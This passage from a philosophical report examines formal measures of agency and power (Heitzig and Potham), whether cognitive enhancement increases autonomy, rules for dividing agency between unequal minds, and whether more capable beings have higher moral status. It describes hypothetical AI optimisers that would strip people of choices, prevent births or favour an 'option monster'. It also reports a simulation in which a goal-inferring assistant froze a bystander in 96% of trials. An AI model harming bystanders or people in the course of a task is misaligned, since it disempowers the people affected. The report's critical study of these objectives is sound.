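Heitzig and Potham give only the formula, so the numbers here are this report's own calculations from it. With z = 2 and no discounting, the best menu has about 19 options for a chooser with b = 3 and about 147 for one with b = 5.

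| Chooser | 19 options | 147 options |
|---|---|---|
| b = 3 | Right 53% of the time, 2.4 bits | Right 12% of the time, 1.1 bits |
| b = 5 | Right 89% of the time, 3.9 bits | Right 50% of the time, 5.2 bits |

The more reliable chooser has more power on any menu with at least two options. Their lead is larger on the long menu, at 4.1 bits, than on the short one, at 1.5 bits.

How fast power grows with reliability (b) depends on whether the number of options grows too. With a fixed menu of 19 options, the most power anyone can have is log2 19, or about 4.2 bits. Raising b from 3 to 5 adds 1.5 bits, but raising it from 5 to 7 adds only 0.3. If the menu is always the size that gives the chooser the most power, each further unit of b adds about 1.4 bits, with no limit. So a superintelligence might have barely more agency than a clever human if both are limited to the same few options, but vastly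 more if they aren't.

The longer menu lowers the weaker chooser's score only because the score gives extra credit for reliability. If z were 1, there would be no best menu size, and the weaker chooser would gain from the longer menu, going from 3.3 bits to 4.2. This extra credit has some odd effects. With z = 2, someone with a b of 3 or more gets the wrong thing nearly half the time on the menu that gives them the highest score, and becoming more reliable doesn't change this, because the best menu grows too. A second option raises the score only if the chooser would pick the one they want more than 71% of the time. If a toddler reaches for the toy she wants 65% of the time, an AI that followed this score would take away one of her two toys.

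The model also assumes that a menu is one long list. Suppose a shop puts 144 options on 12 shelves of 12, and the weaker chooser is as reliable at picking the right shelf as at picking the right option from a shelf. Their power is then 4.6 bits, compared with 1.1 for the same options in a single list. Adding shelves increases this chooser's power more than raising b from 3 to 5 would on the short menu. Heitzig and Potham prove that even someone who reasons perfectly generally gains power when an AI commits in advance to what it would have done anyway, because they then know what it will do and can plan around it.

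In any case, b covers only reliable choice among options already laid out. It leaves out finding new options, planning over many steps, learning, and understanding what others have found. That last ability can matter a lot. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI might tell people everything it discovers in its research, yet gain more power from it than they do because only the AI understands some of the findings.

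They also suggest that b could vary with a person's situation, which would give an AI a reason to put people in situations where they choose well. The AI would have the same reason to make people better at choosing. They expect their AI would teach people useful skills. A drug or implant that raised b would also raise the score.

### Whether enhancing intelligence enhances autonomy

Philosophers who write about enhancement usually discuss *autonomy*, roughly the ability to govern your life by your own judgement. Autonomy matters for agency because agency is what an agent can bring about by its *own* choices, and a brainwashed person may control a great deal through choices that aren't really theirs.

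People who disagree about what autonomy is could still agree that cognitive enhancement increases it, according to Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main theories of autonomy differ. On Harry Frankfurt's, it requires harmony between your desires and your desires about those desires, as when an addict wants not to want the drug. On others, it requires a coherent plan of life, or competence and independence of mind.
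2. On each of these theories, reasoning contributes to autonomy. The addict must notice the conflict and work out how to resolve it. A life plan takes foresight, and an independent thinker must be able to assess what other people say.
3. Cognitive enhancement generally improves the relevant kinds of reasoning, which are logic, understanding and critical analysis.
4. So cognitive enhancement generally increases autonomy, whichever theory is right.

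They add that nearly everyone thinks brainwashing, manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness threaten autonomy, and that all four do so by interfering with a person's reasoning.

Schaefer and colleagues accept that some abilities may have a best level, beyond which people might think so much that they never decide anything. But they doubt that most people have passed it, and they note that good reasoners can also judge when to stop deliberating. They also argue that if reasoning mattered only up to a threshold that most adults already meet, it would be hard to explain why deceiving an ordinary adult reduces their autonomy. Hadisi's *Autonomy as Practical Understanding* also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, set by how well agents understand what they are doing. That kind of understanding differs from general intelligence, since a brilliant mathematician may have no idea why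 he keeps quarrelling with his brother.

Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people are more independent. In a 1951 experiment, Solomon Asch showed that people will give obviously wrong answers about the length of a line when everyone around them does. Schaefer and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which more intelligent people conformed less. These studies found correlations and didn't test whether making someone more intelligent makes them more independent. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on resistance to deception. Enhancement could also create a new kind of dependence. Someone with an implant may see through other people's manipulation but still depend on a company that can switch the implant off or change how it works.

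Authenticity is harder to fit into the argument. Schaefer and colleagues leave it out because they find it too vague, but other philosophers consider it part of autonomy. Racine, Kusch and colleagues (2021), in *Making autonomy an instrument*, treat autonomy as a combination of six abilities: voluntariness, information, self-control, deliberation, authenticity and enactment. Better reasoning should help with deliberation and probably with information, but someone could gain in these and lose in authenticity, and there is no obvious way to weigh the gains against the loss. Lewis (2021), in *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, similarly distinguishes having the capacity for autonomy from exercising or achieving it. An enhancement might improve the capacity while the person goes on living much as before.

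The meaning of authenticity also matters. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* explains that some philosophers think we create ourselves according to our values, in which case enhancement can help us become who we want to be. Others think we have a true self to discover, which an enhancement might alter. A priest might take a drug to sharpen his reasoning and then stop praying. If he stops because he can now see a flaw in an argument he had always relied on, the change comes through his own judgement, and Schaefer and colleagues can reasonably count it as a gain in autonomy. If the drug only dulls his religious feelings, their argument gives no reason to count the change as a gain, even if he now does better on every test of logic.

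Jürgen Habermas objects that genetic enhancement before birth prevents people from seeing themselves as the undivided authors of their own lives, because their parents made an irreversible decision without giving them a chance to respond. Schaefer and colleagues reply that parents who refuse the enhancement also decide without asking the child, and that better reasoning would give the child more control over their later life. Habermas already accepts genetic treatment for grave illnesses because the child would presumably agree to it, and Schaefer and colleagues think the child would presumably agree to greater autonomy too. They also compare enhancement to education, which adults impose on young children too.

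The comparison with education is imperfect, because a pupil can argue with a teacher and later reject the lesson. Even so, Schaefer and colleagues have the stronger argument if what matters is how far people can shape their own lives. But the objection stands, however well a person can reason, if it matters in itself that nobody else designed them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that enhancement increases the scope of someone's agency. Schaefer and colleagues deny that autonomy requires the ability to carry out your goals. So on their view an enhancement could make you more autonomous without enabling you to do anything new.

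### When intelligence and agency come apart

A genius and a fool would both have 0 bits in a bare prison cell that trapped them as completely as the arms of the maze. Real cells permit some control, and a clever prisoner is more likely than a fool to write a book, befriend a guard or notice that the window bars are loose. Intelligence therefore gives an advantage wherever the world permits any control. A jailer who underestimates a very intelligent prisoner may be wrong about what the cell permits.

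A system that only answers questions is a less obvious case. Suppose it answers one yes-or-no question a day. It has no control over anything outside itself if nobody reads the answers, but if a government always follows them, it can influence the world through 1 bit a day, and that bit might decide whether the country goes to war. The system is equally intelligent in both cases. Whether this control counts as its own agency depends on whether it has goals. If it has none, it is more like a very good map, and the agency belongs to whoever asks the questions.

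Enhancing a person's intelligence can even reduce their agency if their circumstances change too. Dena Davis, a critic of genetic enhancement, worries that parents who pay to make a child more intelligent will have a particular life in mind for the child and resist any other. Schaefer and colleagues answer that a more intelligent child could better stand up to such parents, though they admit that very controlling parents would still find ways to impose their plans. Davis's worry is compatible with the claim that intelligence increases agency when circumstances stay the same, because in her example the child's circumstances change as well.

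Someone can also have a lot of agency with little intelligence. A chooser with b = 3 and 19 options has 2.4 bits of power, while a chooser with b = 5 and only three options has 1.5. Much of the advantage of being rich is of this kind. A dull heir with honest lawyers and competent staff can have a house built in another country by asking for it, while a brilliant person with no money can't. The heir relies on other people's intelligence, much as the shopper in the earlier example relies on whoever arranged the shelves.

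An infant king, by contrast, has great permitted control because a whole court is ready to obey him. But he can't give an order that serves any goal, so his exercisable control is hardly greater than any other baby's. If he has a regent, the regent exercises the rest of his permitted control, and the king's agency will grow only as he learns to rule.

### Being able to use more and being entitled to it

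With the world held fixed, a more intelligent being will usually have more exercisable control, up to whatever limit the world sets. It doesn't follow that the being should get more. Schaefer and colleagues considered a similar inference, that if more intelligent people are more autonomous, we have more right to make decisions for the less intelligent. They rejected it, arguing that the remedy for someone's lack of autonomy is generally to help them become more autonomous, as education does, rather than to decide for them.

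More control may not be good for the person who has it. The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that enhancement would bring an "explosion" of responsibilities, since people would have to answer for things that used to be a matter of luck. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, argues that this worry isn't a good enough reason to resist enhancement. Measuring how much control people have can't settle this dispute, which is about whether more control would benefit them.

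Suppose an AI can add 128 options to one of two menus that each have 19. The chooser with b = 5 would gain 1.3 bits of agency, and the chooser with b = 3 would lose 1.3. This is a good reason not to give the options to the weaker chooser. It is a reason to give them to the stronger one only if options should go wherever they produce the most agency, a moral premise that doesn't follow from the calculation. Someone who thought the AI should help whoever has the least agency could accept the same numbers and have it help the weaker chooser in another way.

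## Dividing agency between unequal minds

Economists have long argued about how to divide goods between people who would benefit from them to different degrees. Most of their arguments also apply to agency, since one person may be able to do far more than another with the same land, money or machine time.

### The same resources, different abilities

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objected to theories of justice that compare people only by the goods they have. His main target was the philosopher John Rawls, who used a list of "primary goods" that any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the basis for self-respect. Sen pointed out that people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size, so two people with the same goods may be able to do very different things. He argued that what matters is what goods do for people, and accused Rawls of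 a kind of fetishism for focusing on the goods themselves.

Measuring satisfaction instead doesn't solve the problem. Sen imagines a disabled man who is as content as anyone else because he is naturally jolly, expects little, or hopes for a reward in the afterlife. Judged by his satisfaction, he needs no help, but he still can't do many things that others can.

Sen therefore wanted to compare people by what they are able to do, which he called their capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* traces the idea to this lecture. A reviewer explains in the London Review of Books' *freer than others* that Sen wants the most basic equality to be equality of freedom itself, because Rawls's goods are only means. Equal freedom is close to equal agency, but the lecture proposes only equality of *basic* capability. For example, a society could ensure that everyone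 can get around and still allow large differences in what else people can do.

Enhancement also changes how much people get from the same resources. Suppose an AI has 4 units of some resource to divide between Ann and Ben, who both start with 0 bits of power, meaning each can reliably attain one goal. Each added bit doubles that number. A unit of the resource adds 1 bit to Ann's power and, because of his enhancement, 3 bits to Ben's. If each gets 2 units, Ann has 2 bits (4 goals) and Ben has 6 bits (64 goals).

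### The option monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gets far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising total happiness would mean giving the monster everything. Sen's lecture has a milder version, a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility as a disabled person from any given income. Maximising the total means giving the wizard more money, so the disabled person has fewer pounds and also gets less out of each one. Sen didn't claim that this would happen to every disabled person, since someone can be badly off and still gain a lot from a little extra money, in which case a utilitarian would help them.

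The equivalent for agency is a being that turns every resource into more options than anyone else could. Ben is a mild example. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's bits would give him all 4 units, leaving him with 12 bits and Ann with none. He would still get everything if he gained only 1.01 bits from each unit, compared with Ann's 1.

One reply to Nozick is that no real creature could go on enjoying things so much. This reply is less convincing for options than for enjoyment, because a chooser's power can keep growing with their reliability if they also get more options. Heitzig and Potham reply instead that their measure of capability can't go above 1 for any goal, so nobody's success at a single goal can outweigh everyone else's interests. But a being that can attain a million goals still scores higher than one that can attain ten, because the limit applies to each goal separately.

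Defenders of maximizing total welfare, such as the philosopher Richard Hare and the economist John Harsanyi, argue that it gives equal weight to everyone's equal interests. Sen replied that this looks like equality mainly when people are alike. If everyone benefits from cake in the same way, and each slice adds less than the one before, equal slices produce the largest total benefit and also leave everyone equally well off. He called this "egalitarianism by serendipity". When people benefit differently, you have to choose between giving equal weight to gains and making people equally well off.

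The sum also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose two people are both identical to Ann. If the AI adds up bits, the total is 4 however it divides the 4 units of resources. If it adds up the number of attainable goals, equal shares give 4 + 4 = 8, while giving everything to one person gives 16 + 1 = 17. An AI that counted goals would therefore give one person all the resources even if everyone was equally good at using them.

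### Equal agency and the worst off

To give Ann and Ben equal agency, the AI would give her 3 units and him 1, so that each had 3 bits. Helping the worst off gives the same result in this case. Economists usually state that rule as *leximin*, which selects the distribution that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Ties are broken by how well off the second worst-off person is, then the third, and so on.

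Strict equality and leximin give different results when equality is wasteful. Suppose there are 8 units and Ann can't use more than 3. Strictly equal agency allows Ben only 1 unit, so the other 4 go unused. Leximin gives Ben those 4 as well, because this takes nothing from Ann.

Sen's main criticism of leximin is that it ignores how much people stand to gain. It ranks giving two people 3 and 2 bits above giving them 4 and 1, and also above giving them 10 and 1. It also ignores how many people stand to gain, so one person at the bottom takes priority over a million others. Giving priority to the worse-off person only when a decision affects just two people doesn't avoid this if the rule can rank every possible distribution and compares any two distributions only by people's levels in those two. Sen had proved that, under these conditions, the limited rule implies leximin in full.

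Equal agency also has its own monster, someone who gets almost nothing out of resources. If Cara gained only a hundredth of a bit from each unit, the AI would have to give her 3.96 of the 4 units to make her equal to Ann, leaving each of them with 0.04 bits.

### A total that favours people with little power

Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power in a score that is sensitive both to how much people gain and to how little they have:

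P = −log2 (sum over people of 2^(−x × I))

Here I is a person's power in bits, and x, which must be above zero, sets how strongly inequality lowers the score. When x is 1, each term in the sum is 1 divided by the number of goals the person can reliably attain. If Ann has 2 bits and Ben has 6, the sum is 1/4 + 1/64, or about 0.27, and P is 1.9. Ann's term makes up most of the sum, so the AI can usually raise P most by helping her.

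Two of the axioms behind this formula concern fairness:

- Anonymity: P depends on how many people have each level of power, and not on who they are. Ann with 2 bits and Ben with 6 is as good as Ann with 6 and Ben with 2.
- Transfers: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.

Most of the other axioms carry over from individual power, with people in place of goals, and again lead to a sum with one term for each person. As before, equal discounting, which takes the same number of bits from everyone, must not reverse a ranking. Each term must therefore rise linearly with power, rise at an increasing rate, or level off exponentially. Transfers would leave P unchanged in the first case and lower it in the second, so only the third is left. Finally, adding an all-powerful person must not change P, so that person's term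 must be zero.

Anonymity covers only the people on the list, and whether such different minds should count equally is a separate question. The transfer axiom is also limited, since it applies only when one person gains as many bits as the other loses. If the AI moves a unit from Ben to Ann, he loses 3 bits and she gains 1, so the axiom doesn't determine whether the AI should move it.

### Protecting someone's last choice

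Heitzig and Potham prove that P strongly protects people who have only one choice left. Suppose Ann and k other people each have 1 bit, so each can choose between two goals.

1. Every term in the sum is 2^(−x), so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−x).
2. If Ann loses her last choice, her term becomes 2^0 = 1. The other terms shrink as the others gain power, but they never reach zero, so the sum is now more than 1.
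3. If the sum was at most 1 before, it has gone up, so P has gone down. This is the case whenever k is at most 2^x − 1.

So with x = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for Ann losing her last choice. With x = 3, this holds for up to seven others. Protecting her against 8 billion people with 1 bit each would require an x of about 33. Heitzig and Potham accept that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

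A lower x makes the score more responsive to large gains. With x = 1/2, it ranks 10 and 1 bits above 3 and 2, but 3 and 2 above 4 and 1, a distinction that leximin can't make. But then a large enough gain to one person can outweigh Ann's last choice. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended an x of at least 1 to rule this out.

The protection also depends on how much power the others already have. If they have 10 bits each, x = 1 protects Ann's last choice against gains to as many as 512 of them. But if Dan has no choices, it doesn't protect hers even against a gain to him alone. Taking Ann's only choice to give Dan 2 bits lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.25, so P goes up. The same is true of every anonymous rule on which more power is better. Under such a rule, 0 bits for Ann and 2 for Dan is as good as 2 for Ann and 0 for Dan, which is better than 1 for Ann and 0 for Dan. Someone who thinks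 Ann has a right to keep her choice needs a rule that considers who had it first.

P also falls when the list of people gets longer. With x = 1, one person with 3 bits gives a P of 3, and two such people give a P of 2. An AI that kept updating the list could therefore raise P by preventing births, and it is unclear how it should count minds that could copy themselves. Heitzig and Potham's model uses a fixed list of people, and they expect difficulties with population ethics in very large settings.

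### Who gets the four units

Heitzig and Potham consider how their AI would divide resources between two people who are equally good at using them. It would generally give them equal shares, unless power rose very steeply with resources. The case of Ann and Ben extends their model and doesn't come from their paper. Let x be 1, and let a be the number of units Ann gets.

1. P is highest when the sum 2^(−a) + 2^(−3(4 − a)) is lowest.
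2. At that point, moving a tiny amount of the resource either way makes no difference. A little more for Ann lowers her term in proportion to the term itself. The same amount for Ben lowers his term three times as fast for its size, because he gains three times as many bits. So Ann's term must be three times Ben's.
3. This means that Ben has log2 3, or about 1.58, more bits than Ann.
4. So 3(4 − a) − a = 1.58, which makes a about 2.6.

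| Rule | Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's bits | Ben's bits | Total bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equal resources | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Equal agency, or worst off first | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Largest P | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

Ann gets most of the resource in the last row only because there is enough of it. If the AI had very little to give, all of it would go to Ben until he was 1.58 bits ahead, which takes about 0.53 units. After that, Ann would get three quarters of anything extra, so that both of them gained bits at the same rate. With 1 unit in total, she would get 0.35 and he would get 0.65. Their shares would be equal at about 1.6 units, and she would get more than he did above that. Ben has more power whichever of them gets more of the resource.

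When there is little to go round, an inequality-averse rule can give the weaker person nothing, although many people would expect it to protect her most. If Ann and Cara share 4 units, the same rule gives all of them to Ann, because it gives Cara nothing until Ann is 6.6 bits ahead. Sen objected to this same result in the case of the pleasure-wizard. Raising x to 2 gives Cara 0.67 units, but she gains less than a hundredth of a bit from them, so a defender of the rule could reasonably say that they are wasted on her.

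The same rule works much better with a true option monster. If Ben gained 1,000 bits from each unit instead of 3, he would get only 0.014 of the 4 units and Ann would get the rest. He would still end up with 14 bits and Ann with 4, because the rule limits how much of the resource he uses up but not how powerful he becomes.

Ben's incentive to become enhanced also depends on the rule. If he starts out just like Ann, all three rules give them 2 bits each. After his enhancement, he gains 4 bits and she gains nothing under equal resources. Under equal agency they gain 1 bit each, and under the largest P he gains 2.2 and she gains 0.6. The differences between the rules are greater in a larger society. Suppose Ben lives with 100 people like Ann, and there are 2 units of resources per person. Under equal agency, he loses two thirds of his resources when he is enhanced and gains only 0.01 bits. Under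 the largest P he gains 1.6 bits, so he has a much stronger reason to become enhanced.

### When people want the same thing

In these examples, Ann's power depends only on what she has, but in reality it also depends on what other people do. *Agency — a derivation*, an essay on a personal website, gives the example of a driver who wants the last free parking space. Whether he can have it depends on whether another driver wants it too. The essay concludes that scoring each person's agency separately is futile, and that we should score the whole social system instead.

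This goes too far, because an individual score can allow for other people's goals. Heitzig and Potham average over everything that others might want. If two drivers each want the same parking space half the time, and are equally likely to get it when they both want it, then a driver who wants the space has a 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75% chance of getting it. But you can't tell from the two drivers' individual scores that they can never both park.

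The essay's system score is calculated by multiplying together everyone's chances of success for each possible combination of goals, one for each person, and then adding up the results. These chances assume that people reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. All goals have equal weight, but they also affect the score through their consequences. Someone who wants to become a doctor makes it easier for others to survive an illness, while someone who wants to get to work as fast as possible may make it harder.

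Suppose each of the two drivers wants either to park or to drive on. In three of the four combinations, both are certain to succeed, so each combination scores 1. If both want to park, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1/4, for a total of 3.25. But the chance that both succeed is zero, because there is only one space. Multiplying the chances is correct only when one person's success is independent of another's, which isn't true in this example, even though it is the one used to motivate the score. Using zero instead of 1/4 gives a total of 3, and adding a second parking space raises it to 4.

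The essay also claims that multiplication makes the score fair, since a combination of goals scores zero if even one person is certain to fail. But other combinations can make up for that zero. If Ann and Ben don't get in each other's way, the score is the number of goals Ann can attain multiplied by the number Ben can attain, which is 8 × 8 = 64 if they have equal agency and 1 × 4,096 = 4,096 if Ben has everything. The logarithm of the score is the sum of their bits, so maximizing the score again gives everything to the option monster.

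Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring the power of groups as well as individuals and applying P to all of them. The two drivers as a group could then have the goal of both parking, and a second space would increase their collective power. This is difficult because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra person, and 30 people already form more than a billion.

### Helping one person at another's expense

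An AI assistant can make these conflicts worse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping to achieve it. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with what it was when the assistant acted at random.

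The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment. The researchers tried 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small, so the rates near 50% are hard to interpret. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might also leave them slightly worse off about half the time. The last row is much clearer. The assistant that inferred the user's goal kept freezing the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The assistant trained on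 empowerment already modeled those movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

Freezing someone takes away their agency, but other cases are less clear. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. The bystander counts as disempowered compared with having an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have let them out, but they may have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. An AI that had to avoid disempowering anyone would need to know which comparison to make. Under the stricter one, with the random assistant, it would owe help to everyone it could easily free.

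Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. In 106 of 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before going to their target, an assistant that empowered only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment. The assistant with the combined aim increased it in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. With this assistant, bystanders reached their targets more often and users less often. The simulated worlds were small, and the people in them followed fixed plans and couldn't learn to avoid the assistant, but the results illustrate how an AI that takes other people into account may be less useful to its owner. The equally weighted sum is also the rule under which Ben got everything, so it would protect a bystander only when the user had less to gain.

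Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about the right weights. A commenter on the forum post *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* suggested empowering every agent in the world, weighted roughly by the evidence that it is an agent. That might be sensible for doubtful cases like ants. But people with locked-in syndrome show little outward evidence of agency, so an AI that followed the suggestion naively could empower them less.

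### Minds that can want more things

A more intelligent being may conceive of goals that never occur to anyone else, and this affects every rule that measures agency by attainable goals. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a cellar with the same 16 wines, four each of red, white, rosé and sparkling. Ann cares only about the type, so she has four goals and 2 bits of power. Ben cares about each wine separately. If the bottles have labels, he can attain all 16 of his goals and has 4 bits. Without labels, he can still recognise the type but gets the wine he wants only a quarter of the time. With a reliability exponent of 2, his power is then log2 (16 × (1/4)²), or 0 bits.

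Now suppose an AI has 4 units to divide, and each unit adds 1 bit to either person's power.

| Rule | Ben's units, with labels | Ben's units, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 2 | 2 |
| Equal agency | 1 | 3 |
| Largest P | 1 | 3 |
| Largest sum | Any number | Any number |

If Ben had the same tastes as Ann, he would get 2 units under either equal agency or the largest P. With his finer tastes, he gets one unit fewer when he can satisfy them and one more when he can't, though his cellar is identical to hers. Without labels, he is like the people in Sen's lecture who need champagne and caviar to be as satisfied as others are with a sandwich and a beer. Rawls answered that people are responsible for their own ends, so expensive tastes don't entitle anyone to more. This seems fair if Ben chose to become a wine expert, but less so if his enhancement forces him to notice the difference.

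Ben's score also depends heavily on whether he keeps his simpler goals. If he sometimes wants a particular wine and at other times would accept any red, his list includes Ann's four goals as well as his own 16. Without labels, he then has log2(4 + 1), or 2.3 bits, slightly more than she has, because adding goals to someone's list never lowers their score.

The sum is unaffected in the table only because each unit adds as much to Ann's power as to Ben's. In the original example, each unit doubled the number of goals Ann could attain and multiplied Ben's by eight. This could happen even if the unit did the same thing for both of them, as long as Ben saw eight outcomes worth distinguishing where Ann saw two. An AI that maximised the sum would then give Ben everything because he distinguished more outcomes. An AI that maximised the system score would do the same, since each new goal of Ben's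 creates new combinations.

Judging everyone by the same list of goals would prevent this, and so would giving everyone equal resources, which ignores goals altogether. But a list of ordinary human goals would miss much of what an enhanced person could achieve, so an AI that favoured the less powerful would underestimate that person's power and give them too much.

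## What makes unequal minds equals

Every rule so far for dividing agency treats Ann and Ben as interchangeable. If they swapped abilities, they would swap shares too. Ben, whose enhancement makes him far more capable than Ann, might object that it also makes him more important, so his losses should count for more than hers. Answering that they are both people isn't enough, because he can ask why being a person matters so much if being a more capable one doesn't matter at all.

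Philosophers call his argument the variations objection or the continuity argument:

1. A being has moral status because it has some capacity, such as rationality.
2. People have this capacity to different degrees.
3. If a capacity gives a being status, more of the capacity gives it more status.
4. So people don't have equal moral status.

The comparison with animals supports premise 3. Christiano points out in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism* that animals can also reason to some extent, so if rationality gives people a higher status than animals, it must be because people have much more of it. Egalitarians then have to explain why degrees of rationality matter between species but not among people. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, calls this the "pressure of reason", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Richard Arneson. It doesn't prove that people are unequal,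 but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they are equal.

*A Defense of Basic Equality* (Lipshitz, 2018) imagines a city, Knowersville, whose philosophers have identified the one property that gives people moral status. A cheap, painless chip measures it accurately. Professor Rush then proposes that people with higher readings should get more votes, better schools and priority in rescues. He also proposes that when the government has to violate somebody's rights, it should choose the people with the lowest readings. The citizens who reject his proposals can't say where he went wrong, and they emigrate.

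Suppose the chip reads 10 for a dog, 100 for Ann, between 90 and 110 for her neighbours, 300 for Ben and a million for a superintelligence. These invented numbers make it easier to see which defences of equality would still hold if much greater minds arrived.

A purely practical defence of equality is that we can't measure people's status reliably, our judgements are biased, and people resent being treated as inferiors. The chip deals with the first two problems but not the resentment. Christiano thinks this defence gives up equality as a fundamental moral idea. He does accept that a society couldn't openly base its institutions on who is more rational, because people disagree too much about what is good to agree on who reasons best about it. Agreement would be even harder if the superintelligence designed the chip, since it would have an interest in the result. But Ben could accept all of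 this and still believe he has a higher status than Ann.

### Equality that doesn't rest on a capacity

Some philosophers reject premise 1. One view, which Noema's *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality* traces to Aristotle and Rousseau, is that we are equals because of relationships such as friendship and citizenship, which nobody can enter without others' cooperation. Andrea Sangiovanni instead grounds equality in the wrongness of treating others as inferior. On either view, Ann and Ben can be equals whatever their readings are.

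The superintelligence is a harder case for the first view. If it doesn't want humans as fellow citizens, or if they refuse to accept it as one, the relationship that would make them equals doesn't exist. The same problem arises for any group of humans that a society excludes. A defender of the view can say the exclusion is wrong, but then has to explain why excluding Ann from citizenship is wrong and excluding the dog isn't. The obvious explanation is that Ann has capacities the dog lacks, which brings back premise 1.

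Utilitarians can also avoid the premise. If equal pleasures count equally, any being that can feel pleasure has a sort of equal status, but this status follows from the theory and doesn't explain what we owe anyone. It guarantees only that equal pleasures get equal weight, so it wouldn't stop an option monster from taking everything.

### Points inside a circle

The best-known reply to premise 3 comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) held that people are owed equal justice if they can have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning a rational plan of life. A sense of justice makes people willing to support just institutions, and they feel guilty when they act against it. People have these abilities to different degrees, but anyone who has them to a certain minimum is owed every guarantee of justice.

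He compares this to a circle. Some points inside it are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Being inside is a *range property*, an all-or-nothing property held by everything whose underlying capacity lies within a given range. If the range starts at 50 on the chip, Ann, Ben and the superintelligence have the property equally, and the dog lacks it.

The usual objection is that the range is arbitrary. Kirby asks why it should matter more than one that starts slightly higher or lower. If nothing explains why differences stop mattering at 50, the reply assumes equality instead of defending it. A speaker at the AAP (2026) conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, went further, concluding that existing accounts can't justify the threshold and so have to accept that status comes in degrees.

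Christiano thinks something new appears where the range starts, which would make the range less arbitrary. Rational beings can think about values as values, question their own impulses, and revise the norms they live by. As far as we can tell, other animals can't. He argues that it is therefore wrong to use a rational being merely for someone else's purposes. You can apply this principle to each being without comparing it to others. If the principle is correct, it would be wrong for the superintelligence to use Ann as a mere tool, however much higher its reading is than hers.

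Kirby replies that the ability to reflect on norms also comes in degrees. A being either has some of this ability or has none, just as an object either has some length or has none, but we can still ask why having more of it doesn't give someone a stronger right not to be used. Christiano partly concedes this. He says that if someone has to go overboard from a lifeboat, a difference in the strength of these rights could be a reason to push out the person with the least rational capacity (Ann, if the others aboard are Ben and the superintelligence).

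### Whether the range has an upper limit

Rawls's wording sets only a minimum, whereas a circle has an edge all the way round. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in a passage that Kirby quotes, notes that a range could also have an upper limit. If the limit were 200, Ben's enhancement would have moved him out of the range. It would be absurd for him to lose a person's rights by becoming cleverer, so an upper limit makes sense only if there is a higher status above it.

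Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* points out that on many common views, superhumans might have moral standing only because they exceed the same threshold as everyone else, which would make them our equals, not our superiors. Christiano is less sure that only one threshold matters. People traditionally thought that God and the angels had a higher status than humans because of their vastly greater rational capacities, so we already have some idea of what a relevant difference above the threshold would be. Someone who believes in a single threshold has to argue that nothing important changes between a score of 100 and a score of a million. Calling personhood a range property with no upper limit doesn't show this, and it leaves open whether a "post-person" could have a higher status.

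### Differences that come from luck

Rawls also suggested that a greater capacity for justice is like any other advantage in the "natural lottery". Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the contingency argument. People don't have higher or lower status because of their race or gender, which are unchosen and morally arbitrary. On this argument, differences in ability above the threshold are arbitrary in the same way.

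Floris objects that reaching the threshold is also a matter of luck. If Ben's extra 200 points shouldn't count because he got them by luck, then neither should the 50 points that make Ann a person.

A defender could reply that being a person depends less on luck than having a particular level of ability does. But a small difference in luck would only justify giving personhood somewhat more weight than ability, not ignoring ability completely. The role of luck also varies from person to person. Suppose two infants both grow up to be persons, but one was born with a severe cognitive disability that made this much less likely. If personhood matters more when it depends less on luck, it matters less for the disabled child, and the two aren't equals.

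Christiano suggests another difference between the two sorts of luck. Giving a chimpanzee human rationality would replace it with a new kind of being, whereas a human who became more rational would remain the same being. Floris doubts that the second claim always holds. He imagines Sara, who has a complex plan for her life and fully understands her obligations. If she could grasp only a few principles of justice and make only simple choices, it is quite unclear whether she would still be Sara.

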